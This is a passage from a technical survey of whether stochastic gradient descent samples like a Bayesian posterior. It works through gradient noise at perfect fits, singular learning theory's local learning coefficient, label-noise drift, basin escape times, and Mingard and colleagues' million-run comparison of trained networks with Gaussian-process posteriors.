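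Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in small image classifiers and found it far from isotropic. The rank of its covariance matrix, which counts the independent directions that receive noise, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. To look for circulation, they trained a very small network for 100,000 passes through the data. The movements of the weights contained slow periodic components, and the weights at distant times remained correlated.

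The noise measurements are the stronger evidence, because slow relaxation in flat directions would also keep distant weights correlated, and a gradual drift could add slow components to the movements. The theory also assumes that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the circulating force has no sources or sinks. As Chaudhari and Soatto note, people usually train deep networks for only a few passes, so even a correct account of the stationary distribution might not describe where training stops.

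### Noise disappears at a perfect fit

All of the stationary distributions above require gradient noise at the minimum, but there is none when a model fits every example exactly. For squared error, each example's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by the gradient of the prediction. If every error is zero, the gradient of any batch is also zero, so SGD stops there at any learning rate and batch size.

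A one-weight model shows how SGD can converge when the model fits every example but keep moving when it can't. Suppose the model predicts $wx$, the training inputs are 1 and 3, and the targets are 2 and 6. Setting $w=2$ fits both examples exactly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, the first example multiplies the remaining error in $w$ by 0.9 and the second multiplies it by 0.1. Both steps shrink the error, so $w$ converges to 2 without overshooting. Now change the second target to 7. The best compromise is $w=2.3$, where the gradients on the two examples are 0.3 and −0.3. These average to zero, but each step uses only one example and so moves the weight by 0.03 in one direction or the other. The run therefore never settles.

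*Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021) proves that the noise covariance is zero everywhere on the set of perfect fits, and notes that the popular model of SGD as exact gradients plus constant Gaussian noise misses this. For squared loss, *Accelerating SGD with momentum for over-parameterized learning* (2018) shows that the variance of the gradient falls with the square of the distance to a perfect fit. *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) uses the absence of noise at the solution to prove that SGD with a constant learning rate converges exponentially fast, under conditions that include a convex loss. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) explains that SGD keeps a small residual error if the noise at the solution is small but positive.

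The local sampling that Mandt and colleagues describe therefore can't occur at a perfect fit, because it requires noise that stays constant and reaches every direction. Many practical networks keep some noise because they never fit perfectly. Conflicting labels and weight decay leave nonzero gradients on individual examples at the minimum. A log-probability loss for classification usually approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so its noise fades gradually. Chaudhari and Soatto found nearly the same noise spectrum at 20%, 40% and 100% of training, which suggests their networks hadn't come close enough to a perfect fit for the noise to fade.

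In the model $f=w_1+w_2$, SGD stops when the sum reaches 2, and the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its initial value. A Langevin sampler would keep moving, because its injected noise doesn't depend on the errors, and would eventually cover the posterior distribution of differences. SGD needs many runs to cover that distribution, each starting from a new draw from the prior.

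## Theory of networks whose solutions form connected sets

The solutions of $w_1+w_2=2$ form a straight line. A neural network's solutions also form connected sets, but these sets bend and can cross one another, and the loss rises more steeply beside some parts than others. A posterior assigns probability to each part of such a set according to the volume of low-loss weights around it. Whether SGD does the same depends on what moves the weights along the set after they reach it.

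### Why solutions form curves and surfaces

Fitting one number exactly imposes one equation on the weights. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, point out that $n$ such equations in $D$ weights leave a smooth surface of dimension $D-n$ if the gradients of the $n$ predictions are linearly independent. The weights of a million-weight network that fits 50,000 numbers could then move in 950,000 independent directions without losing the fit.

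More data doesn't always single out one set of weights, because different weights can compute the same function. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives this as the usual reason the best weights form a curve or surface instead of a point.

Even a network with two weights can have a solution set that is smooth or one that crosses itself, depending on the training target. If the weights $a$ and $b$ are applied in sequence, the network predicts $abx$ from input $x$, so only the product $ab$ affects the predictions. With a single training example of input 1 and target 1, the solutions are the two branches of the hyperbola $ab=1$, which are smooth. If the target is 0 instead, the solutions are the two axes, which cross at the origin.

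The loss is constant along a solution set, so its curvature there is zero in at least one direction. With squared error and the usual factor of one half, the curvatures at $(1,1)$ on the hyperbola are 2 and 0. At the crossing, both are zero. In the quadratic theory of a single minimum, the posterior variance is proportional to one over the curvature. This is infinite in directions where the curvature is zero, so the volume around such a minimum has to be measured in some other way.

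### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how fast the volume of nearby good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" tightens. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. In the simplest case, for small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

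The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's extension of Bayesian statistics to models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

For the quadratic loss $w^2$, the good weights lie between $-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. Their volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. For the quartic loss $w^4$, the volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.0001$, these volumes are 0.02 and 0.2. Making the tolerance 16 times stricter divides the first volume by 4 but the second by only 2. When $\lambda$ is smaller, a larger fraction of the nearby volume remains as the tolerance gets stricter.

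An ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda=d/2$, and its curvatures affect only the constant $c$. Each completely flat direction lowers $\lambda$ by one half, so a smooth solution surface of dimension $D-n$ has $\lambda=n/2$, half the number of directions in which the loss rises.

Crossings add a logarithm. For the loss $a^2b^2$ on the square from $-1$ to 1, the volume is $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1+\tfrac12\ln(1/\varepsilon))$. The general law is

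$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^{m-1},$$

where the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. At the origin of this example $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, while elsewhere on the axes $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$.

The posterior mass of a region falls roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$ with the number of examples $n$, and the free energy is the logarithmic form of this relation. With 10,000 examples, a flat prior and equal minimum loss, the quartic well above has about ten times the posterior mass of the quadratic one.

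Exact values of $\lambda$ are rare. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists results for deep linear networks and a few other families, but general formulas even for three-layer networks remain largely unknown. Lau and colleagues instead run a Langevin sampler that a penalty holds near the trained weights $w^*$, and compute

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average sampled loss}-L(w^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\ln n}.$$

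The formula works because a sampler in a well of shape $w^{2k}$ has an average excess loss of $1/(2k)$ in units of $1/(n\beta)$. This gives 1/2 for the quadratic well and 1/4 for the quartic, which match their values of $\lambda$.

When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum gave a lower estimate of $\lambda$ and better test accuracy. SGD's settings therefore seem to affect which kind of solution it finds. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker found little correlation between the learning rate and $\lambda$ in small digit classifiers, and they attribute the correlation with batch size to the estimator's sensitivity to batch size. Even if SGD reliably favored low $\lambda$, it might not find each region in proportion to its posterior mass.

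### Drift along a smooth set of solutions

On the hyperbola $ab=1$, one can follow exactly what training does to the position along the curve. Let $r$ be the prediction error, $ab$ minus the target. A gradient step changes $a$ to $a-\eta rb$ and $b$ to $b-\eta ra$. Squaring and subtracting gives

$$a_{t+1}^2-b_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2r_t^2)\,(a_t^2-b_t^2).$$

As the learning rate goes to zero, the error vanishes before the factor on the right has any effect, so $a^2-b^2$ keeps its initial value, like $w_1-w_2$ in the linear model. But the end points no longer match the posterior, so the exact result for linear models fails with just two weights in sequence, even without gradient noise. If $a$ and $b$ start as independent Gaussians with variance 1, $a^2-b^2$ has variance 4 both before and after training. Conditioning the same prior on $ab=1$ gives a variance of about 5.7.

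In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied training with a fresh random error added to the target at every step. Even a network that fits the true targets perfectly then still receives nonzero gradients. Suppose the target in the example is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. At $ab=1$ the error is always 0.5 in size, and with a learning rate of 0.02 each step shrinks $a^2-b^2$ by about one part in 10,000.

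A run that starts on the curve at $(2,0.5)$ therefore moves toward $(1,1)$. The curvature across the curve is $a^2+b^2$, which falls from 4.25 to about 2.4 after 10,000 steps and approaches its minimum of 2. After a disturbance, the weights return most of the way to the curve in only about a dozen steps. This difference in speed also appears in Blanc and colleagues' experiments, where networks first fit the data and then move slowly along the zero-error set toward simpler functions.

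Their theorem covers networks of any depth and width with squared error, if the model has bounded derivatives up to third order. A zero-error setting attracts label-noise SGD only if it minimizes the average squared length of the gradient of the network's predictions among nearby zero-error settings. In the example, this quantity is again $a^2+b^2$. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the local result to long distances. They proved that label-noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on curvature. The penalty has strength $\eta\sigma^2/B$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the label noise. Large learning rates penalize the largest curvatures most.

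The drift makes runs more alike. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 12 points from a curve. Without label noise, five random starts gave five visibly different functions, all with zero training error. With label noise, ten starts led to simple interpolations of the points. In the two-weight example, label noise moves the variance of $a^2-b^2$ from 4 toward 0, while the posterior's variance is 5.7. So although label noise may improve generalization, here it makes the end points less like posterior samples.

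Li, Wang and Arora give the general account for very small learning rates, over a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Noise that points along the solution set survives as random motion on it. Noise across the set averages out, but it leaves a steady drift because the loss isn't exactly quadratic. What a run does after it fits the data therefore depends on the type of noise:

| Noise at a perfect fit | Motion along the solution set |
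|---|---|
| Ordinary small batches, squared error | None, because the noise is zero |
| Fresh label noise | Steady drift toward lower total curvature |
| Isotropic noise | Random motion, with a drift toward wider parts |

Only isotropic noise gives something like posterior sampling. A Langevin sampler, which uses isotropic noise, spends time in each part of the solution set in proportion to the width of the low-loss region around it. A posterior with a flat prior distributes its mass in the same way.

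The drift can still reduce the number of training examples needed. Li, Wang and Arora analysed a linear model with coefficients of the form $u_j^2-v_j^2$, where the true rule uses only $\kappa$ of the $d$ inputs. Label-noise SGD learns the rule from a number of examples proportional to $\kappa\ln d$, while gradient descent from a very large initialization needs a number proportional to $d$.

Ordinary training might produce a similar drift if the data are hard to fit. Blanc and colleagues note that label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on data in which every input appears twice with conflicting labels. They leave open whether the same holds for difficult data in general.

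### Escape from one basin to another

These results describe motion within one basin. Li, Wang and Arora note that jumping to another basin should take a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the drift occurs over about 10,000 steps, while an escape time that grows as $e^{1/\eta}$ would be about $10^{43}$ steps. Larger learning rates and smaller batches shorten the escape time.

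Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, derived an escape time for SGD by adapting a classical argument from chemistry and physics. Let $\Delta L$ be the height of the barrier, $h_a$ the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, and $h_b$ the size of the negative curvature at the top of the pass. The mean escape time, in steps multiplied by the learning rate, is

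$$\tau=\frac{2\pi}{h_b}\exp\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{h_a}+\frac{1-s}{h_b}\right)\right],$$

where $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. The minimum's curvature appears inside the exponential because Xie and colleagues take the gradient noise to be proportional to the curvature.

If $\eta=0.1$, $B=10$, $\Delta L=0.05$, $h_b=1$ and $s=1/2$, SGD takes about 1.4 million steps to escape a valley with curvature 1 and about 15,000 to escape one with curvature 10, so it stays about 90 times longer in the flatter valley. With Langevin noise, the ratio would be only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The ratio of the two valleys' posterior masses is also $\sqrt{10}$ if they are equally deep and otherwise alike, so this theory predicts that SGD oversamples flat basins relative to the posterior.

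Doubling the batch size raises the ratio from 90 to about 8,100 and lengthens the stay in the flat valley to 30 billion steps. A practical run would end long before reaching these long-run proportions, so its starting point would matter more than the escape rates.

The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic around both the minimum and the pass, that the run settles into a steady distribution within a valley before it leaves, and that the noise is weak. The basic formula also assumes a single most likely route, but it can be extended to several routes by adding their rates. Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a standard ten-dimensional function and on small networks trained on four tabular data sets, with 100 simulated escapes per setting. The logarithm of the escape rate varied with batch size, learning rate and curvature as predicted. They varied the curvature by rescaling all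 the weights of the same network, which tests the formula more directly than it tests how SGD chooses among naturally different solutions.

Two assumptions fail on the solution sets above. Small-batch noise can't be proportional to curvature, because at a perfect fit under squared error the noise is zero but the curvature across the set isn't. Xie and colleagues also ignore directions with zero curvature because, they argue, SGD doesn't diffuse along them, but a posterior does spread along those directions.

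Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, solve the escape problem for connected and even crossing solution sets, though only for isotropic noise. If a Langevin process has the long-run density $e^{-L/T}$, its mean time to cross a barrier of height $h$ in $d$ dimensions is proportional to

$$T^{\lambda-d/2}\,(\ln(1/T))^{m-1}\,e^{h/T},$$

where $\lambda$ and $m$ describe the most singular part of the starting well. For an ordinary bowl, $\lambda=d/2$ and the classical formula returns. Lowering $\lambda$ by one half at $T=0.01$ makes the stay ten times longer, if the constants are equal. A greater volume of good weights thus holds the process for longer as well as attracting more posterior mass. The formula assumes that every lowest route between the two wells crosses the same ordinary pass. Wang and Zhu caution that an extension to SGD would have to deal with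 noise that changes with the weights.

### The pull toward more singular points

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asks how a Langevin process moves within a solution set that may have crossings. The process is

$$dX_t=-\beta\nabla V(X_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_t,$$

where $V$ is the training loss, $B_t$ is isotropic random motion and $\beta$ is large. The loss can be any nonnegative function that equals its own power series around each point. As $\beta$ grows, a process that starts with zero loss can't move far from the zero-loss set, and the problem is to find the motion that remains.

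Larsson analyzes the family $V=x_1^{2k_1}x_2^{2k_2}$. For $k_1=2$ and $k_2=1$, the loss is $V=x_1^4x_2^2$, and the zero-loss set consists of the two axes. Close to the $x_1$-axis and away from the origin, the loss is quadratic in $x_2$, so $\lambda=1/2$. Close to the $x_2$-axis and away from the origin, it is quartic in $x_1$, so $\lambda=1/4$, which makes the $x_2$-axis the more singular part.

Suppose the process starts on the $x_1$-axis at $x_1=1$. It fluctuates rapidly across the axis, in the $x_2$ direction, and moves slowly along it. The force along the axis is

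$$-\beta\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_1}=-\frac{4\beta V}{x_1}.$$

The fast fluctuations happen in a quadratic well, where the average of $\beta V$ is 1/2. Substituting this average gives an equation for the slow motion:

$$dx_1=-\frac{2}{x_1}\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_t.$$

The pull toward the origin is 2 at $x_1=1$ and 20 at $x_1=0.1$. It arises because the low-loss channel around the axis has a width proportional to $1/x_1^2$, and random motion is more likely to carry the process toward the origin, where the channel is wider. The average of $x_1^2$ falls by 2 per unit of time, so a process that starts at $x_1=1$ reaches the origin after half a unit on average. If $\beta=1/\eta$ and the noise has the matching size, one unit is $1/\eta^2$ steps, or 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

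At the origin, the process leaves the $x_1$-axis for good and continues on the $x_2$-axis. The fast fluctuations are now in the $x_1$ direction, in a quartic well where the average of $\beta V$ is 1/4. The same calculation gives

$$dx_2=-\frac{1}{2x_2}\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_t.$$

This pull is too weak to trap the process. The average of $x_2^2$ grows by 1 per unit of time, and the process repeatedly passes through the origin without stopping there.

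Larsson classifies these motions as Bessel processes, which describe the distance of a random walker from the origin in a space whose dimension needn't be a whole number. Their dimensions here are $1-k_1/k_2=-1$ on the $x_1$-axis and $1-k_2/k_1=1/2$ on the $x_2$-axis. If the dimension is zero or below, the process stays at the origin once it gets there. When $k_1=k_2$, both dimensions are zero, so the process stops at the origin. That case includes $a^2b^2$, which is, up to a constant, the loss of the two-weight network with target 0.

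For a general loss, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into parts on which $\lambda$ and $m$ are constant and derives a candidate motion on each. Within the region under study, a process can leave a part only for a more singular one. This suggests that the process ends in the most singular part it can reach by moving continuously through zero-loss weights. A more singular part elsewhere would hold more posterior mass, but the limiting process would never reach it. At finite $\beta$, a Langevin process can still move back to a less singular part, so the movement is one-way only in the limit.

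Larsson doesn't prove that the Langevin process converges to this motion, or that the motions on separate parts can be joined into a single process. The results also require isotropic noise and a smooth enough loss. The smoothness requirement excludes the common ReLU activation function because it has a corner.

The drift depends strongly on the type of noise. Suppose a model predicts $x_1^2x_2$ with a target of 0, so its squared error is proportional to the same $V$. Under label noise, Li, Wang and Arora's formula gives a pull along the $x_1$-axis proportional to $x_1^3$. At $x_1=0.1$ this pull is 1,000 times weaker than at $x_1=1$, whereas Larsson's is ten times stronger there. The label-noise drift keeps slowing and never reaches the origin, so it never switches to the more singular axis.

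*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) likewise notes that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck along a flat direction. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether singular geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Larsson's result provides a mechanism for the isotropic case.

### Slow diffusion and accessibility

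Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to describe SGD itself, including how slowly it explores. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the start grows as the square root of time. They report that network weights move more slowly than this late in training, and they compare SGD to a fluid seeping through a porous material. Low-loss regions are the pores. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes their volume, and a second number, the spectral dimension $d_s$, describes how fast the run spreads into that volume. The distance travelled is then

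$$R(t)\propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)}.$$

The estimates for a language model with a million weights, trained on short children's stories, are $\lambda=32$ and $d_s=21.4$. The exponent is about 0.33, so 100 times as many steps move the weights 4.7 times as far, compared with 10 times for ordinary diffusion.

From these numbers they define an effective diffusion rate at a chosen length scale $\xi$,

$$D_\xi=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}.$$

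Where this rate is roughly constant and Hennick and De Baerdemacker's friction coefficient is set to 1, the long-run density is proportional to $e^{-L(w)/D_\xi}$. With a flat prior, this is a tempered posterior with $\beta=1/(nD_\xi)$. Regions with different $\lambda$ have different temperatures. They interpret the tempering as a correction for accessibility, because the posterior includes all the good weights in a region, while SGD can occupy only those it can reach.

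They tested for slow diffusion in language models, image classifiers and many small networks trained on handwritten digits. The power law fitted the three language models well, with an $r^2$ of 0.98. But they calculated $d_s$ by multiplying the fitted exponent by $2\lambda$, so a good fit confirms that movement is slow but not the role of $\lambda$. Their check that $d_s$ stays below $\lambda$ has the same limitation, because it only tests whether the exponent is below one half.

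Their 50 digit classifiers, which had the same architecture but different random starts, are more informative. The estimates of $\lambda$ all lay between 18 and 24, while $d_s$ ranged from about −0.3 to 15.5. The exponents therefore ran from roughly zero to 0.33, and differences in $\lambda$ explain little of that range. Something else about each run must have determined how freely the weights moved.

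To compare SGD with a posterior, they used two-moons data, an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points, repeating the training from 500 random starts, and discarded the runs that failed to converge. They estimated the posterior with a Langevin sampler, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often each method landed in each cluster. SGD landed in one cluster more often than the posterior sampler did. After tempering with $\xi=0.5$, the two distributions were nearly the same, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where zero is a perfect match.

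This agreement is weaker evidence than the small number makes it seem. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose $\xi$ by scanning how it changed the divergence between the observed and predicted SGD distributions, so the fit helped to set the temperature. Choosing $\xi$ on one data set and testing it on another would be much more convincing. The formula also reverses direction at $\xi=1$. For a fixed $d_s$, a lower $\lambda$ means faster diffusion when the length scale $\xi$ is above 1, but slower diffusion at $\xi=0.5$, the value used in the test.

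The theory assumes a steady state, which the conference abstract qualifies with "if it exists", and batches large enough that gradient noise doesn't dominate. The theory also replaces SGD's noise, which differs between directions, with a single diffusion rate. The supporting proof shows that the error from this replacement becomes small as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But all of the noise becomes small in that limit, and the ratios between the noise in different directions stay the same. Those ratios prevent SGD from matching a posterior near an ordinary minimum.

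The test also can't measure accessibility well. Hennick and De Baerdemacker started the Langevin sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest $\lambda$, and ran it for about 10,000 very small steps each time. A region that no SGD run reached would probably be missing from both distributions, even if it held a lot of posterior mass.

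## Experiments comparing many trained networks with the Bayesian posterior

The claim that SGD is almost a Bayesian sampler comes from a 2021 paper by Mingard and colleagues, who trained one network a million times and counted how many runs ended at each solution. They also ran smaller versions of the experiment on other networks and tasks. Their main comparison located the posterior without using any training runs, so it is a more independent check on whether SGD's end points are distributed like posterior samples than the two-moons test, where the posterior sampler started from solutions SGD had already found.

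### Two probabilities of the same function

To count functions, Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of 100 test images, since comparing networks on every possible image is impossible. Their tasks have two classes, so each network's labels form a string of 100 zeros and ones. Every network in the comparison labels all the training data correctly, so only the test labels can differ.

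Mingard and colleagues estimated $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f\mid D)$, the chance that training ends at the function $f$, by training networks from random starting weights. They stopped each run after the first full pass through the data that left every training label right, then recorded the string. If 20,000 runs in a million give the same string, its estimated probability is 0.02. They left out runs that never reached perfect training accuracy.

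The other probability, $P_{\mathrm B}(f\mid D)$, is the posterior probability of $f$ under the all-or-nothing likelihood, which doesn't involve gradients at all.

### A Gaussian process in place of the posterior

Generating random networks until enough of them fit 10,000 labels would take far too long. Mingard and colleagues therefore relied on the infinite-width limit, where the prior is a Gaussian process with covariance $K$. Let $X$ be the training images, $X_*$ the test images and $y$ the training labels, coded as −1 and 1. After conditioning on the labels, the outputs at the test images are jointly Gaussian with

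$$\text{mean}=K(X_*,X)\,[K(X,X)+\sigma^2I]^{-1}y,$$

$$\text{covariance}=K(X_*,X_*)-K(X_*,X)\,[K(X,X)+\sigma^2I]^{-1}K(X,X_*).$$

The constant $\sigma^2$ is 0.002, which allows for SGD stopping at a low squared error rather than exactly zero. Each draw from this distribution gives 100 real numbers. Labeling the positive numbers 1 and the rest 0 again gives a string of 100 labels.

Suppose there is one training image, with label 1, and one test image, and that $K$ is 1 for each image with itself and 0.5 between them. The output at the test image then has mean 0.50 and variance 0.75, so about 72% of draws label it 1.

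These formulas apply to squared error. For cross-entropy, the log-probability loss that is more common in classification, the posterior has no exact formula, so Mingard and colleagues approximated it with a method called expectation propagation. This method tends to underestimate probabilities, so they multiplied its results by a constant for each task, which was 3.59 for handwritten digits and about 115,000 for movie reviews. The cross-entropy comparisons are therefore a poor test of whether training and the posterior give functions equal probabilities, though they are a reasonable test of whether both rank functions in the same order. They also cover only functions that training found, so they can't reveal functions that the posterior favors but training misses.

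### A million runs on handwritten digits

The main experiment used squared error and avoided both problems. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It was trained on 10,000 images in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.01. Mingard and colleagues trained it a million times and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process.

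On average, the trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images and the posterior draws 1.61%. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. For these functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods.

About 23,000 SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior draws, while only about 400 posterior draws gave functions that no SGD run reached. So SGD spreads a little more of its probability over unlikely functions, which fits its higher error.

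There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images, and Mingard and colleagues stress how remarkable it is that both methods concentrate on the same few tens of labellings. Much of that narrowing follows from accuracy alone. Only about 167,000 labellings have three errors or fewer, so any two methods with an error rate below 2% would concentrate on a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The two methods also make the same mistakes at similar rates, which is more informative.

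An analysis in the paper's appendix suggests a simpler description of the match. A few test images are much harder than the rest, and errors on different images are close to independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of the chances of getting each image right or wrong. If three images are hard, with error rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, those three numbers determine the probabilities of all eight possible functions. Hundreds of matching function probabilities may therefore reflect agreement on the error rates of a few hard images. That agreement is still a real finding, but it is easier to achieve than the number of functions suggests.

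### Other optimizers, networks and data

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with four common variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each weight: Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta. Function probabilities correlated with the posterior for all four, but test error varied. With cross-entropy loss and batches of 128, the mean test error was 2.20% for Adam and 1.02% for RMSprop. Changing the batch size affected error as much as changing the optimizer. Adam's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches improved generalization.

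The posterior is the same in all these runs, so it can't explain the differences. Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order effects because a factor of two is small compared with the many orders of magnitude over which function probabilities vary. For someone choosing an optimizer, though, halving the error rate is a large effect.

Changing the architecture changes the posterior, and the results of training changed with it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs, adding max-pooling (which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch) to a convolutional network raised the probability of the most accurate function under both Adam and the posterior. With squared error, SGD and the Gaussian process both produced one particular function more than 99% of the time.

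The match was much weaker in other experiments. The table shows how much of each distribution's probability lies in functions that both methods found. All the results in it use squared error.

| Task | Share of training's probability | Share of the posterior's probability | Mean test error, training | Mean test error, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.70% | 99.96% | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Movie reviews, recurrent network | 77.0% | 54.1% | 5.22% | 5.04% |
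| Radar signals from the ionosphere | 99.8% | 43.1% | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels randomized | 24.3% | 99.3% | 13.4% | 5.80% |

Sample size explains some of the low figures. When probability is spread over a great many functions, even two samples from the same distribution share few of them, and the movie-review comparison had only 2,200 training runs. But sampling error can't explain why randomized labels raised SGD's test error to more than twice the posterior's. SGD still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability there, but it also found a great many with very low posterior probability.

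The match was closer with more training data. With only 1,000 digit images, functions in the posterior sample accounted for about 40% of Adagrad's probability. The agreement is therefore closest when the labels are clean and plentiful, and the data and the prior together leave few plausible functions.

Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel's prediction, which describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitesimal steps. Its mean error, 1.69%, was close to the other two. But about a third of SGD's probability was on functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel's distribution. The cause is unknown, though Mingard and colleagues suspect the infinitesimal learning rate. The result counts against any explanation that rests on width, because if the network is wide enough for a Gaussian process to describe its prior, the matching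 theory of wide-network training should describe SGD at least as well as the posterior does.

One smaller experiment avoided the infinite-width approximation. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, and 32 of these formed the training set. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights ten billion times and kept every draw that fitted the training set, a method known as Guess and Check. SGD's probabilities correlated with this nearly exact posterior and were of similar size. With cross-entropy, SGD gave the most likely functions about twice their posterior probability. The experiment used only target functions that random networks produce fairly often, because otherwise too few draws would have fitted the data.

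### Why the prior might dominate

Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic reason to expect that training will roughly match the posterior when the volumes of different functions are extremely unequal. Suppose one function has a million times the volume of another, and training distorts each probability by up to a factor of ten. The first function is still at least 10,000 times more likely. If the volumes differ only by a factor of two, the same distortion can easily reverse the order.

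Randomizing the labels makes the posterior less concentrated on a few functions, and the match with SGD weakens, as this argument predicts.

Mingard and colleagues also compare training to evolution. In models of RNA evolution, a search tends to first reach the structures that the most genetic sequences produce. This doesn't require the search to explore every structure or settle into a steady state. The analogy suits experiments that stop training as soon as the network fits the data.

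The volumes are so unequal, on this account, because random networks strongly favor simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported this bias in 2018. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, give its form as

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ now stands for the complexity of the function, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They substitute a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns in the list of outputs.

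The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. If the prior probability of each function falls as $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the bias toward simplicity is slightly weaker, and the prior falls as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total probability grows as $2^{0.2K}$, so a level 100 bits more complex is about a million times more probable. Random networks would then almost always compute complex functions.

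Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether this bias toward simplicity causes good generalization by varying it in ten-layer networks that learned functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The networks used tanh activations, for which drawing the random weights from a wider Gaussian weakens the bias. The researchers compared standard deviations of 1 and 8, training on half of the 128 possible input combinations. On simple targets, the less biased networks generalized much worse and usually learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both kinds did poorly.

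Wider initial weights also change where training starts, so poor generalization could in principle come from the training path instead of the prior. A second test speaks to this. With $m$ training examples, the predicted probability of ending at complexity $K$ is

$$P(K\mid D)\propto P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\varepsilon)^m\big\rangle,$$

where $P(K)$ is the total prior probability at that complexity and $\varepsilon$ is a function's error rate. The average is over the five most accurate functions of complexity $K$. The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the chance that a function fits all the examples, which for an error rate of 10% and 64 examples is about 0.1%. The formula contains no information about training, yet it reproduced the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both widths and several targets.

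In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee twice asked for a statistical test of the similarity, and the final paper includes quantitative measures of it in a supplementary figure. Another referee objected that the setting was "extremely unrealistic", and the researchers replied that Gaussian process calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar posteriors. They also found that a wider spread of initial weights worsened generalization on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they could not repeat the quantitative prediction because those tasks are too large for them to calculate the likelihood.

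These small networks provide good evidence that the prior shapes generalization, but Mingard, Rees and colleagues don't claim that the prior explains everything training does. They think SGD probably enables networks to learn useful internal features, and that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases the optimizer introduces.

### Limits of the comparison

A match between the end points of many runs and the Bayesian posterior gives no evidence that any single run explores. Each of the million runs could have gone straight from its random start to the nearest function that fits. All the variety would then come from the random starting weights, as it does in sample-then-optimize with linear models. Each run also stopped at its first perfect fit, so it could not move among solutions afterwards.

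The experiments also measure only the most probable functions. A million runs can't measure a probability far below one in a million, while the average function that fits the digit data has a posterior probability of about $10^{-30}$. Mingard and colleagues can calculate the posterior for functions with many errors, and they find that it falls roughly exponentially with the number of errors. They conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall in the same way. Larger test sets make the problem worse, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs required, so 200 images would take about a trillion runs.

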